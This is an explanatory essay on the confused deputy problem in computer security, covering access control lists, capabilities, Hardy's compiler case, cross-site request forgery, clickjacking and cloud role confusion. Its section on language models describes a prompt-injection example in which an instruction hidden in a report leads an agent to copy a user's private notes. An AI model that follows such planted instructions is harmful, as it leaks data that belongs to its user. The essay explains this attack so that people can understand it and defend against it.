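# The confused deputy problem and its return when people act on an AI's requests

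## How do computers decide what a program may do?

The confused deputy problem is a fault in computer security. A program with broad privileges, called the deputy, carries out a request from a party with fewer privileges, producing an effect that the rules would have refused the requester directly. The requester doesn't need to break into the deputy, which legitimately holds the privilege but uses it for a purpose that whoever granted it never intended. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that overwrote a billing file at a user's request. Since then, one school of operating-system designers has argued that the solution is to change how systems grant access. The same arrangement is now common with AI systems, which send requests to software and people who can do far more than the AI can. Whether the same diagnosis applies depends on some ideas about access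 control, most of them older than Hardy's paper.

### Users, programs and resources

An operating system keeps track of resources, users and programs. Resources are whatever needs protecting, mostly files but also printers, network connections and other programs. Users are accounts, each with a number. People can access files only through programs. A running copy of a program is called a process, and each process has the number of a user account. When one process starts another, the new one inherits that number, according to the manual pages of Arch Linux, a version of the Linux operating system. So nearly everything a person launches after logging in runs under that person's number.

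The blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) gives an everyday example. When someone editing a document in Microsoft Word clicks "Save", Word sends the operating system a request to write to the document's file. The operating system checks whether the person has permission to write to that file, but it doesn't check which program sent the request, so a malicious word processor would also pass.

Computer systems first added protection to keep one user's malice or mistakes from harming the others. In *Protection* (1971), Butler Lampson pointed out that the same reasons hold equally for programs. Systems that check only the user's number apply this reasoning to users but not to programs.

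### One table, read two ways

Lampson's paper also supplied the standard picture of who may do what, the access matrix. It is a table with a row for each party that can act, a column for each resource, and in each cell the kinds of access that party has. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, a technical report from 2003, use a small one:

| | /etc/passwd | /u/markm/foo | /etc/motd |
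|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | nothing |
| Bob | read | nothing | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

On a Unix machine, /etc/passwd lists the accounts, /etc/motd holds the message shown at login, and /u/markm/foo belongs to a user. Alice may write to foo but, oddly, not read it.

A real machine has many files and most cells in the table are empty, so storing the whole table would waste space. Designers instead split it by row or by column.

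If the table of permissions is divided by columns, each file has a list of the parties that may use it, called an access control list. The list for /etc/motd has two entries, which allow Bob and Carol to read the file. Unix file permissions are a compressed version of access control lists.

Splitting the access matrix by rows gives each party a list of the things it may use. Bob's list has two items, one for reading /etc/passwd and one for reading /etc/motd, and each item is a capability. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and permits its use. Unforgeable means that a program cannot make one by writing down the right characters. Anyone can type the name /etc/passwd, but a capability has to come from the system or from another party that already holds it. In one of Lampson's designs, capabilities are stored in a read-only block of memory that only the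 supervisor, the privileged core of the operating system, can create.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, compare protection to a guard at a door who checks that something the visitor has matches something the guard knows. With an access control list, the guard has a list of names and the visitor proves who he is. With a capability, the visitor presents what they call "an unforgeable ticket", and his name does not matter. This image helps, but Miller and colleagues object that a person can carry a key without knowing which door it fits, or point at a door without having the key, whereas in nearly all capability systems that people have built, a capability both identifies a resource and grants access to it.

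Access control lists and capabilities differ in which way their pointers run. An access control list is stored with the file and points to users, so a program that wants the file needs a separate way to specify it. It uses a name, such as /etc/motd, which carries no right to anything. A capability is held by the program and points to the file, so the program can specify the file and exercise its right to use it in a single act. Miller and colleagues begin with this difference in their rebuttal of what they call the Equivalence Myth, the belief that lists and capabilities are the same data organized in two ways. The computer scientist David Wagner let them name him as a former believer.

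Lists and capabilities also differ in practice. A list can only name parties that last long enough for someone to write them down, which in practice means user accounts. In 2003 Miller and colleagues knew of no list-based system that treated each running process as a separate party, while capability systems routinely did. The table also shows only what is allowed at one moment, so two systems with identical tables can later allow quite different things. Lampson gave rules for changing the table (for instance, the owner of a file could add entries to its column, and a domain could pass on a right marked as copyable), but most later teaching left them out.

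Linux uses the word "capability" differently. It splits the powers of its administrator account into pieces called "capabilities". One of them overrides the permission checks on files in general. It identifies no particular file, so it is not a capability in the sense used here.

### What happens when a program opens a file

Unix, from which Linux takes its rules for files, is the plainest example of the list-based approach. To read Alice's file /home/alice/budget.txt, a program makes a call named open() to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The manual page *open(2)* lists the call's arguments, none of which is a credential: a path, which is the file's name; flags, which specify whether the program intends to read, write or both; and the permissions for any file that the call creates.

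The kernel looks up the file's permissions itself. According to *path_resolution(7)*, the manual page on how Linux turns a name into a file, it starts at the root directory and walks down through "home" and "alice", checking at each directory whether the process may search it. The file has three sets of permission bits, each with one bit for reading, one for writing and one for executing. If the user number on the process matches the file's owner, the first set applies. If it doesn't, but the process belongs to the file's group, the second applies. Otherwise the third applies. Alice might set her budget so that processes under her number can read and write it, processes run by colleagues in the group can only read it, and anyone else's get the error "Permission denied". On a traditional Unix system, a process under the administrator's number skips these checks.

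The program gives only a name, and its right to access what it named comes from its surroundings. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens when a worthy enough person walks up to it. This is convenient, but a program working for two parties at once cannot specify, when it calls open(), which party's rights it means to use.

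Ambient authority also makes programs far more powerful than their jobs require. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, gives the card game Solitaire as an example. Solitaire needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game to a file the player chooses. On the widely used systems of 2003, it ran with all of its player's permissions, so it could have searched the player's email and sold the interesting parts without breaking any rules. Saltzer and Schroeder had set out the contrary principle of least privilege in 1975, under which every program should operate with only the privileges its job needs.

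When a call to open() succeeds, the program gets back a small whole number called a file descriptor, which is an index into a table of the files that the process has open. The program then reads and writes through that number, which keeps referring to the same file even if somebody deletes the file's name or attaches it to something else. Lampson described this pattern in 1971, with an identity check on first access that yields a capability for every later access. Miller and colleagues consider file descriptors nearly, but not quite, true capabilities.

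An ordinary Unix machine already contains both styles of access control. Two commands that copy a file show the difference. In Miller and Shapiro's example, a user types "cp foo.txt bar.txt". The shell starts the program cp and passes it the two names. Because the user might type any names, cp must be able to open anything the user can open. If the user instead types "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the shell opens both files itself and passes two file descriptors to the program cat, which copies from one to the other with the same result. Unix still runs cat with all the user's privileges, but for this job cat needs only the two descriptors.

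### Permission and authority

The matrix records what each party may do directly. It leaves out what a party can cause by getting somebody else to act, which is what matters in the confused deputy problem.

Permission is what a party may do directly under the access rules. Authority is every effect the party can bring about, including effects through others that respond to its requests. Alan Karp, who has published on access control, illustrated the difference in August 2026, in a mailing-list thread that began with *Permity* (Nicol, 2026), a proposal to merge the two words. If you have permission to call a service that updates a database when you call it, you have authority to make that update, even though you have no permission to touch the database. Karp added that if the service changes its behaviour, your authority changes while your permissions stay the same.

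In one example, a web server keeps its home page in a file that only the administrator and the server program have permission to read. But the server's job is to send the file's contents to anyone who visits the site, so every visitor has authority to see what is in it. The file is therefore not a safe place for secrets, although someone who looked only at permissions might conclude that it was.

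Miller and Shapiro give a similar example with two people. Bob has no permission to read /etc/passwd, but Alice does, and she is willing to send him copies of the text. This gives Bob authority to read the file, which depends on Alice's permission to read it, her permission to talk to Bob, and her behaviour. An analyst who knows only the permissions can still work out an outer limit on Bob's authority by assuming that everyone along the way will pass on whatever they can. The result is either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Resolving a "maybe" requires knowing how the parties in between behave, even in capability systems.

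Specialists still disagree about these terms. In the same thread, Matt Rice complained that "authority" suggests somebody authorised the effect, and said he would prefer "ability" for power that leaks out by accident. David Nicol wanted "permission" to mean what society allows and "authority" to mean what the machinery can do. Karp replied that neither is social in any sense he understood. Mark Miller, who has spent decades on capability systems, defended the existing words and classed the confused deputy as one kind of excess authority, in which a party ends up with more authority than anyone intended to give it. His own earlier usage was looser. *Capability Myths Demolished* uses "authority" for plain access to a resource, and the phrase "ambient authority" keeps that older sense, since it refers to a stock of permissions.

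### Where language models come in

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a fragment at a time, using statistical patterns learned from an enormous quantity of writing. On its own it does not open files or send email. Much of the time, people use it only as an adviser. For example, someone asks why a disk is full, the model gives an explanation and a command that would delete an old directory, and the person decides whether to run the command.

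Developers can also connect the model to other software. They give it descriptions of some operations, and its output may then contain a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text with the name of an operation and the details it needs, such as "read file" and "notes.txt". The host program that runs the model finds the tool call in the output, carries it out, and adds the result to the text the model receives next. An AI agent is a language model that works in this loop, pursuing a task over many steps and choosing each next step based on the results so far.

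When an AI agent opens a file, the model outputs the file's name. The host program passes that name to the kernel in a call to open(), and the kernel checks the host program's user ID, which is often that of the person who started it. The model itself has no row in the access matrix. An operator can limit the agent's reach by running the host under a separate account with fewer rights, but the model still supplies only the name, and the right to use it still comes from the host's account.

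Unlike most older programs, a language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of files, web pages and emails in the same form, as text, and nothing reliably keeps the two apart. Prompt injection is text in the material an AI system reads that the system follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Suppose Alice tells an agent to summarise a report that Bob wrote, and Bob has included in it an instruction to copy Alice's private notes to a shared folder. If the model produces the matching tool calls, the host opens the notes under Alice's user number and the kernel's check passes. Bob's permissions have not changed, but his authority now includes reading Alice's notes.

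The adviser that suggested deleting a directory had no privileges, so its suggestion takes effect only if a person with the necessary rights types it in. For the agent, a program enters the command. What happens when the party making a request has few privileges and the party carrying it out has many?

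## What went wrong with the compiler that overwrote the billing file?

The billing records disappeared even though every program involved did what it was written to do. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* calls this a "nearly true story" with inessential details changed. It happened in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold customers time on its computers. Hardy already knew of capabilities and liked them, but this incident convinced him that they were necessary. When he published the story in 1988, he was senior architect at Key Logic, which had built an operating system on capabilities, so he also had a product to recommend.

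### The licence and the lost file

Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix did. One of its programs was a compiler, which translates the code people write into code a machine can run. The compiler, FORT, was in a directory called SYSX, so users started it by typing "RUN (SYSX)FORT". They could also name a file to receive optional debugging output.

Hardy and his colleagues also wanted to know which language features people used, so they made the compiler write statistics to a file called (SYSX)STAT. The compiler's own code contained that name, so users never typed it. To let the compiler write to the file, they gave it a privilege called "home files license", which allowed a program to write to files in its home directory. The compiler's home directory was SYSX.

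The system's billing information was in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. The accident took four steps:

1. A user who had come to know the name (SYSX)BILL gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open a file of that name for writing.
3. The operating system checked the compiler's privileges, found the home files license, and opened the file.
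4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing information.

The same request would have failed under the user's own permissions. Hardy gives no motive for the user, but the compiler would have overwritten the billing records whether the user typed the file's name out of curiosity or to sabotage them.

### Why checking the file name doesn't help

Hardy considers several ways to make the compiler more careful about the names that users give it, and rejects them all.

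The compiler could refuse any output file outside the user's own directory, but users have good reasons to send output to other directories. It could refuse only names in SYSX, but that name didn't exist yet when the programmers wrote the output code. This rule would also sometimes be wrong, because a person with legitimate access to SYSX might want debugging output there. The compiler could refuse the exact name (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to modify the compiler whenever a new one was added.

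The compiler is the wrong place for all of these checks, because which files in SYSX are sensitive, and who may write to them, depends on decisions that administrators make and change long after the compiler is finished.

According to Hardy, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. At that time the compiler ran only with its user's permissions, so a user who named a forbidden file would have been refused. The code became wrong, without being changed, when somebody gave (SYSX)FORT home files license. To notice the danger, that person would have had to examine every place in the compiler that wrote a file, including those unrelated to statistics. Hardy adds that it isn't clear what to do about those places even once they have all been found.

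Changing the operating system's rules did not solve the problem either. Its designers kept adding clauses that let programs open files in certain situations, and each new clause created security holes in programs that had been safe. When they added restrictions, they broke programs that had been working legitimately. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions under which a program could open a file, they included fourteen boolean operators ("and"s and "or"s).

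### Two masters

Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". He uses "authority" in its older, looser sense, and in Karp's terms the compiler had two sets of permissions. One came from the user, whose permissions pass to any program he runs, and the other came from the compiler's home files license. The compiler needed the license to write statistics and the user's permissions to write debugging output, but a request to open a file could not specify which set applied. The operating system allowed the request if either set was enough.

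Giving a program its user's permissions carries the danger already seen with Solitaire, that the program may abuse them. Hardy calls this the Trojan horse problem and describes it as a companion to the confused deputy. In the compiler's case, the user benefited from the program's permissions instead.

To address this problem, the designers of Tymshare's system added a system call to "switch hats" that let a program choose one of its two sets of permissions before opening a file. The compiler could then use the user's permissions to open the debugging file, and a request for (SYSX)BILL would fail, as it should.

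This works for the compiler, but it was still unsatisfactory. Some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the new call didn't cover privileges unrelated to files. Hardy saw no obvious way to generalise the fix, which required changes in many parts of the system. Any such scheme also relies on programmers to choose the right hat every time, and one who forgets reintroduces the original flaw.

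Hardy asks the reader, as an exercise, to show that access lists do not solve the problem. Suppose Tymshare had dropped home files license and given every file in SYSX its own access control list, which could include programs as well as users. The list for (SYSX)BILL would leave out the compiler, so the billing records would be safe. But the list for (SYSX)STAT would have to include the compiler so that it could record its statistics. A user who named (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file could still make the compiler overwrite the statistics. Hardy hints at this when he reminds the reader that (SYSX)STAT needs protection too. Narrower permissions are well worth having because they limit the damage, but they don't remove the fault. The compiler has a legitimate reason to write to (SYSX)STAT, and the list records only that it may do so.

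*ACLs Don't* (2009), a paper from HP Laboratories, states that access lists cannot produce correct decisions when more than two parties interact, because the information needed for the decision is lost as a message passes from one party to the next. At Tymshare, for instance, the operating system received a request from the compiler, and nothing in the request showed that the user had supplied the file name.

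Hardy concluded that a program should receive a file and the right to use it together, as a capability. Most systems kept their access lists, and the same fault appeared in software unrelated to compilers.

### A browser carrying somebody else's cookie

On the web, the fault is called cross-site request forgery. In a mailing-list message, Mark Miller lists an August 2000 post by Kragen Sitaker as one of the earliest diagnoses of confused deputies on the web.

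A website has to recognise the same visitor from one click to the next. When Alice logs in to her bank, the bank's server sends her browser a cookie, a short piece of text that identifies her session. The browser stores the cookie and attaches it to later requests to the bank, so Alice doesn't have to type her password for every page.

Suppose that Alice, still logged in to her bank, opens a page that an attacker controls. The page contains a hidden form, already filled in with the attacker's account number and an amount, and a script that submits it to the bank's money-transfer service as soon as the page loads, without Alice seeing it. Her browser attaches her cookie, as it does with every request to the bank. The server finds a valid cookie and makes the transfer. The attacker never learns Alice's password or sees the cookie.

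Barth, Jackson and Mitchell (2008), in *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*, point out that browsers let a website send requests to any network address, and they put the cost of the attacker's equipment (a domain name, a security certificate and a web server) at $10. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need a website. If a forum lets people post images, he can give the bank's address as the location of an image, and every reader's browser will try to fetch it. This works against sites that let a simple fetch change something, as some did even though the web's standards forbid it.

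According to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks*, websites verify that a request came from an authorised user's browser and mistakenly treat this as proof that it came from the user. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, an essay on web attacks, compares the browser to Hardy's compiler. A browser works for its user, with the user's passwords, and also for every website whose pages it displays. The hostile page supplies the bank's address, as the Tymshare user supplied (SYSX)BILL, and the browser supplies the privilege. The roles are partly reversed, because here the extra permissions belong to the user and the request comes from a page the user happened to open.

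Gmail had this flaw in 2007. Barth and colleagues report that an attacker used it to plant a mail filter in David Airey's account that forwarded his email and let the attacker take over his domain name. They add in a footnote that Airey later repudiated the incident. The flaw was real, but the Airey case is weak evidence that it harmed anyone.

A hostile page can exploit a browser's network access as well as its cookies. If Alice works behind a company firewall, the page can use her browser to send requests to internal machines that the attacker cannot reach. Barth and colleagues also described an attack in which the forged request contains the attacker's own user name and password. The browser logs Alice in to a search engine as the attacker, and her searches are then saved in his search history, where he can read them. In a version involving PayPal, the victim adds her credit card to the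 attacker's account.

The most popular defence in 2008 was a secret token. The bank puts an unguessable value in each form it sends to Alice and rejects any transfer request without it. A hostile page can still compose a form, but it would have to guess the value. Waterken describes this as a move away from ambient authority, because a request must now include the token that authorises it rather than rely on cookies alone. The defence is easy to get wrong, and sites often forgot to protect their login forms because there is no session to tie the token to before login.

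A second defence is to check which page a request came from. Browsers can report this in a line called the Referer header, and a site can reject requests that came from elsewhere, but the header is often missing. To find out how often, Barth and colleagues placed advertisements on two networks and recorded the requests from 283,945 browsers that displayed them. Over unencrypted connections, the header was often removed, apparently for privacy reasons. This was rare over encrypted connections, where a site that required the header would have worked for 99.9% of the people in the experiment. For the longer term, they proposed an Origin header, which reports the site but not the exact page. Like Hardy's switch-hats call, both headers indicate whose request it is, but the browser adds them automatically, so a programmer doesn't have to remember to do it.

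Twenty-five years after Sitaker's post, the flaw ranked third in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from fourth the year before. According to the same list, none of the flaw's cases appear in the catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited, so the rank is not a measure of actual harm.

### A click on an invisible button

In clickjacking, the attacker loads a page from another site, such as a webmail account or a settings page, in a transparent frame on top of something enticing, such as a game. The user tries to click on the game, but the click lands on an invisible button above it. OWASP, which publishes guidance on web security, describes a notorious case in which the hidden page was the settings page for Adobe's Flash plugin, and the click gave Flash animations permission to use the computer's camera and microphone. A secret token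 in the form doesn't prevent this, because the form is genuine. Specialists disagree about the root cause. Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, in *Clickjacking*, consider it to be that the attacker shows a sensitive button out of context, which suggests fixing what users see. Waterken again blames ambient authority, because the browser fetched the private page with the user's cookies when a hostile page named its address. The essay points out that an attacker could skip the frame and switch the browser to the dangerous page an instant before the user clicks. If the page's address contained an unguessable secret, neither trick would work.

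### One customer's role, another customer's request

*The confused deputy problem*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the standard account of the problem in cloud computing. A customer hires a vendor, Example Corp, to monitor its spending. The customer creates a role, a set of permissions in its account that Example Corp can take on temporarily, and gives Example Corp the role's name. Example Corp does this for many customers. If a second customer signs up and enters the first customer's role name as its own, Example Corp takes on that role, as it is allowed to do, and shows the second customer the first one's data. Role names aren't secret, so the second customer only has to learn or guess one.

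According to NCC Group's *Demystifying AWS' AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* (2019), the general problem is that the vendor needs a way to prove on whose behalf it is taking on the role. AWS provides an external ID for this. Example Corp assigns 12345 to the first customer and 67890 to the second, and the first customer sets its role to accept only requests that include 12345. When the second customer submits the stolen role name, Example Corp sends 67890 with it, and AWS refuses the request. AWS doesn't treat the number as a secret. The protection depends on the vendor choosing the number and always sending the one that belongs to the customer who is asking.

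So this defence also depends on the deputy, and vendors often got it wrong. The security firm Praetorian tested 90 vendors, most of them in cloud security, for *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors*. It found that 37% had not implemented the external ID correctly. Another 15% showed the ID as uneditable on the screen, but their servers accepted an altered value.

The largest cloud providers have made the same mistake. According to Brandon Evans's *Cloud Vendor Integrations Gone Wrong*, he and a colleague reported a confused deputy in February 2024 in Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a service that checks customers' cloud accounts for weaknesses, and Microsoft rated it "Critical". Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Apigee Cross-Tenant Data Exfiltration via Confused Deputy* describes a June 2026 case in Apigee, a Google service that companies use to manage connections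 between programs. Apigee's analytics software regularly read a table in each customer's project. An attacker could replace his own table with a stored query that pointed at another customer's files, and the software would run the query with its own, much broader credentials and return the contents. The attacker did not have to name the victim's file in a request to Apigee, because the software picked up the name from the data it was reading. Google told Tenable on 23 July that it had fixed the flaw by adding stricter checks to the software that runs those queries.

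## Why does handing over a capability instead of a name fix it?

Tymshare's hat-switching call, the web's secret tokens and Amazon's external ID all still rely on giving the deputy a name, but add something to show whose privileges should apply. In Hardy's own solution, the user hands the compiler a capability to the output file instead of its name. Users can't hand over a capability they don't have, so a user with no access to the billing file can't get the compiler to write to it.

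### The compiler case again

In this design the compiler permanently holds a capability to the statistics file, (SYSX)STAT. A user who runs the compiler passes it a second capability, to the file where he wants his debugging output. The compiler writes statistics through its own capability and debugging output through the user's. The compiler needs no file names, and the system doesn't consult rules about who may open which file, because each capability already includes the right to write.

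A user who has learned the name (SYSX)BILL can type it, but the compiler requires a capability there, and a name isn't one. He would have to get a capability to the billing file from someone who holds one, and that person would be giving him direct access to the file. An administrator who holds one can pass it to the compiler, which will then write to the billing file, as it should. A check on the file's name couldn't distinguish the administrator from the user, because both would supply the same name.

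Without the home files license, the compiler can't reach the billing file at all, so the statistics file is the harder test. An access list couldn't protect that file because the compiler must be able to write to it. Under capabilities, the user can't exploit the compiler's access. He has no capability to the statistics file, and nothing he can put in his request refers to the compiler's capability.

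The lecture slides *Object Capabilities* (Heiser, 2025) show the attack in code, using the compiler gcc and its log file. In the access-list version, gcc receives file names as text and opens the files with its own privileges, so when Alice gives the log as her output file, gcc overwrites it. In the capability version, Alice can pass gcc a file only if she has access to it. She types the same command, but she has no valid capability for the log to send, so gcc's attempt to open it fails.

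Before they built a capability system, Hardy and his colleagues feared that it would use most of its storage to hold capabilities. He reports that their systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones built on access lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. He gives no figures, and he was selling one of these systems. He also warns that some designers who added capabilities to a traditional system got more of the combined disadvantages than of the benefits.

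### The same repair on Unix

An ordinary Unix machine can do something close to this with file descriptors. In a University of Texas lecture on the compiler case, a small launcher program with few permissions sits in front of the compiler. The launcher asks the kernel to open the debugging file that the user chose. If that is the billing file, the kernel refuses before the compiler receives anything. Otherwise the launcher passes the compiler an open descriptor, say number 3. A process can't reach somebody else's file by guessing descriptor numbers.

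When a user copies a file with cat, the shell acts as the launcher by opening both files and passing them to cat, whereas cp receives only their names. In *The Structure of Authority*, Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005) ask how little access each program needs. An administrator could restrict cat to the two files it has been handed, but can't reduce cp's privileges without breaking it.

The same difficulty affects sandboxes, which restrict a program to a list of permissions fixed when it starts. Nobody knows then which files the user will want, so the list allows either too much or too little. Adding permissions on demand brings, in the paper's words, "a torrent of annoying security dialog boxes". A request that carries its own access gives the program only the access it needs, when it needs it.

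Names are hard to get rid of entirely. In the mailing-list thread *String processing errors*, Karp (2026) gives the example of a shared folder. Alice gives Bob access to everything in /data, including files she will add later, so Bob has to use text to say which file he wants. If he asks for "../etc/passwd", where the two dots mean "the folder above", a careless program will leave /data and open the system's list of accounts. The usual defence is to inspect the text for such tricks. Karp proposes instead that Alice keep a table that matches each name in /data to a capability. Bob can then open only the files listed in the table, and "../etc/passwd" is not listed.

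Somebody can change what a name refers to before, during or after a lookup. Jonathan Shapiro, a co-author of *Capability Myths Demolished*, was less sure that capabilities solve this problem, and pointed out that capability systems have it too. It arises wherever a system turns text into access, so capabilities protect best when that happens once, on the requester's side.

### The two properties that do the work

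Miller and colleagues trace the protection to two properties of a system. They use "authority" in its older sense of access to a resource. The first property, *no designation without authority*, means that whoever specifies a resource always conveys access to it in the same act. The second, *no ambient authority*, means that a program must select which right it is using each time it uses one.

If ambient authority is allowed, a deputy such as the Tymshare compiler can't separate the rights it was given by different parties. It can't identify which rights it is using, so it can't track what each one is for.

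A system can ban ambient authority and still let names travel separately from access, as with ordinary keys and doors. In Miller and colleagues' simplified version of the story, the compiler legitimately uses the billing file to record bills. Suppose it keeps its key to that file on a ring with other labelled keys. A user names the billing file for his debugging output and hands over a key that doesn't fit. If the compiler tries only the user's key, the door stays shut. But if it tries every key on the ring until one works, its own key opens the door and the debugging output overwrites the billing file. The programmer therefore has to keep track of which key came from whom and why. Vendors who use Amazon's external ID have to do the same kind of matching, and many got it wrong.

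A capability both names a resource and grants access to it, so the step of pairing a name with access disappears. A user who specifies a file also supplies the access to it. This rules out ambient authority without a separate rule, because every request must specify its resource, and specifying it always means presenting the access. The requester therefore always chooses which access to use.

Miller and colleagues rate several real systems on this basis:

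| System | No designation without authority | No ambient authority | Confused deputies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix file permissions | no | no | danger |
| SPKI certificates | no | yes | better |
| Unix file descriptors | yes | yes | best |
| Capability operating systems such as KeyKOS | yes | yes | best |

SPKI uses signed certificates, each granting access to a resource it names. Anyone can read the name and repeat it without the certificate, so a deputy is safe only if each certificate arrives attached to the request it is meant for and the deputy keeps track of which belongs to which. File descriptors prevent the confused deputy problem as well as full capabilities do. They are weaker in another respect, because one process sends a descriptor to another over a channel that an access list controls.

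### Are lists and capabilities the same thing?

The fix works because access lists and capabilities differ in more than how they store the same table. Miller and colleagues call the belief that they don't the Equivalence Myth. They argue, among other things, that a security system also needs rules for changing the table, and that the two traditions use different rules. In the list-based systems they knew of, whoever may edit a file's list can generally change every entry on it, while in a capability system each program manages the entries in its own row, passing on what it holds. And since a list points from the file to its users, a program has to get the file's name separately, so no access-list system can have the property of no designation without authority.

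In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk turned this informal reply into a theorem. They defined a small programming language and gave it two sets of rules. The access-control rules check a program's rights when it writes to a location. The capability rules check earlier and stop a program from obtaining a reference that it has no right to write through. They proved that the access-control rules allow every step the capability rules allow. The access-control rules also allow some steps that the capability rules block. For example, if a program may write to location 1 but not to location 2, access control lets it store a reference to location 2 inside location 1, because it writes only to location 1. The capability rules block this, because the program would first have to obtain the reference to location 2.

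The difference matters because a confused deputy uses that stored reference. The Tymshare user was free to hold the name (SYSX)BILL and pass it along, and the problem arose when a program with more rights used it. The capability rules in the proof are idealised because they check every value a program computes, which would be very slow in practice. Real systems mostly rely on making capabilities unforgeable. The same paper also proves that capabilities stop the compiler attack but not every attack of its kind.

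### Capabilities travel only along existing connections

An old objection is that capabilities will spread if possession alone grants access. A program could pass copies to other programs, which could pass them on again, with no list to show who has access. Several papers from the 1980s onwards concluded that capability systems can't confine a program, meaning they can't stop it from leaking what it has been given.

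The objection would hold for metal keys, which a person can copy and give to anyone he meets. In the systems people built, a program can send a message only to something it already holds a capability to. If Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol, she needs capabilities to both of them. Miller and Shapiro state the rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no path connects two groups of programs at the start, no member of either group can create one, because the introduction would have to come from a program connected to both.

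Their example is a pocket calculator. Cassie buys one from Max, whom she doesn't trust. She can still type in her finances because she can see that no wires come out of the box. In the software version, Max puts his calculator's code into a program called a factory, whose own code they both trust. The factory holds Max's code and nothing else. When Cassie asks it for a working calculator, she supplies all the capabilities the new program starts with. Although Max wrote the calculator's code, the calculator can't send him a message unless Cassie gives it a way to. She wouldn't have this assurance if Max offered the calculator as a website, because a program that is already running may have connections she can't see.

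The best-known argument that capability systems can't enforce confinement came from W. E. Boebert in 1984. He imagined a program with low clearance that stores its capability for writing to a low-security area inside that same area. A program with high clearance, which may read downwards, picks up the capability and uses it to write secrets where the first program can read them. The attack works if capabilities can go wherever data can. Nearly all capability systems keep the two apart, so a program that may read another's data can't necessarily take capabilities from it. The exception Miller and colleagues give is the password-style system, in which a capability is a string of bits that a program can copy like any other data. Such systems need extra mechanisms to enforce confinement.

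### Why cleverness doesn't help

A filter that inspects names is in a contest with whoever writes them, and a more inventive requester finds more ways of disguising a forbidden file. Capabilities don't depend on this contest. Miller and Shapiro distinguish data, which is limited by knowledge, from access, which is limited by permission. If a program can work out a number, even somebody's private key, then it has that number. Working out everything there is to know about the billing file doesn't give it a capability to the billing file. (Password-style capabilities are again weaker, because there the protection is only that the string is too hard to guess.)

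Researchers have since proved versions of this for code they know nothing about. *Formalizing, Verifying and Applying ISA Security Guarantees as Universal Contracts* (2023) defines the property as a bound on arbitrary untrusted code, which can't exceed the access conveyed by the capabilities it starts with. *Cerisier* (2026) describes how such a proof goes. The first instruction the adversary's program executes could be any instruction the machine has, so the proof checks each one. In most cases, the machine afterwards still contains only values that are safe for the adversary to hold, so the same argument applies to the next instruction. Instructions that hand control to someone else's code need a separate argument. The proof assumes nothing about the adversary's plan, so it holds however clever the plan is.

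*Griotte* (Rousseau, Georges and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for an idealised version of CHERIoT, which combines a processor that has hardware capabilities with a very small operating system. In one example, a trusted component has two private variables, b and c, both set to 0. It gives an unknown component B access to b, then checks that c is still 0. Next it sets b to 42, gives an unknown component C access to c, and checks that b is still 42. The proof shows that both checks always succeed, whatever code B and C contain. B can't reach c from b by address arithmetic, and it can't pass its access to C because neither component has an entry point into the other. If B could call C, the second check could fail.

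The guarantee covers only what the requester can reach with the capabilities it holds. A cleverer requester may still be better at getting another party to act for it, or at finding a fault in the underlying machine.

### What the guarantee assumes

The kernel, or whatever else enforces the rules, has to be correct. In Griotte this includes about 150 lines of assembly code that manage calls between components, which Rousseau and colleagues also verified. The best-known verified kernel is seL4, a small capability-based kernel whose developers proved mathematically that its code meets its specification. According to the seL4 whitepaper, the proofs assume that the hardware works, that the specification means what people think it means, and that the proof-checking software is right. They don't cover timing channels, in which one program learns another's secrets from how long things take.

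The developers report no functional-correctness defects in the verified code since they completed that proof in 2009. Over the same period they found defects in unverified parts, such as the startup code and the support for multiple processor cores, according to seL4's page on its proofs. The page also warns that the system must be set up correctly. If an administrator gives two supposedly isolated programs write access to each other, the kernel will enforce that configuration.

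The deputy also has to use the requester's capability for the requester's object. Hardy's compiler holds two capabilities when it runs, and a programming error could send the debugging output to the statistics file. Miller and colleagues concede that "no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs". The user can't cause this error by choosing a clever file name, but it may still harm him.

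Karp and Matt Rice disagreed in the 2026 thread about how much this matters. For Karp, the important question is who designates the resource. If the deputy designates its own log file, there is no problem, but if someone else does, there is a vulnerability. Rice answered that a deputy which designates the log itself is still "one logic error away" from confusion. He prefers an arrangement he credits to Hardy, in which the compiler never holds the log file while it works for Alice. Instead, it holds a capability to a small separate program that writes to the log for it. Because the compiler doesn't have the log file, it can't hand it to Alice or mistake it for her output file.

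## What can a program still cause when everyone uses capabilities?

Even in Rice's arrangement, users affect what goes into the compiler's log, because it records which language features their programs use. Someone could distort the statistics by compiling thousands of programs full of some obscure feature. He would never name the log or hold a capability to it, and the compiler would write every entry using a capability it holds legitimately.

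This hardly matters for statistics, but the same route can be used for a serious attack. Rajani and colleagues, who proved that access control and capabilities differ, showed in the same paper that capabilities stop the attack on the compiler but not several closely related attacks. In their reading, earlier work, including Hardy's, had seemed to imply that no confused deputy could arise in a system where naming a thing always conveys access to it.

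### When is a program free of confused deputy attacks?

To prove this they needed an exact definition, and they believed nobody had written one before. Their definition depends only on what memory contains when the program finishes, not on how the adversary misleads the deputy.

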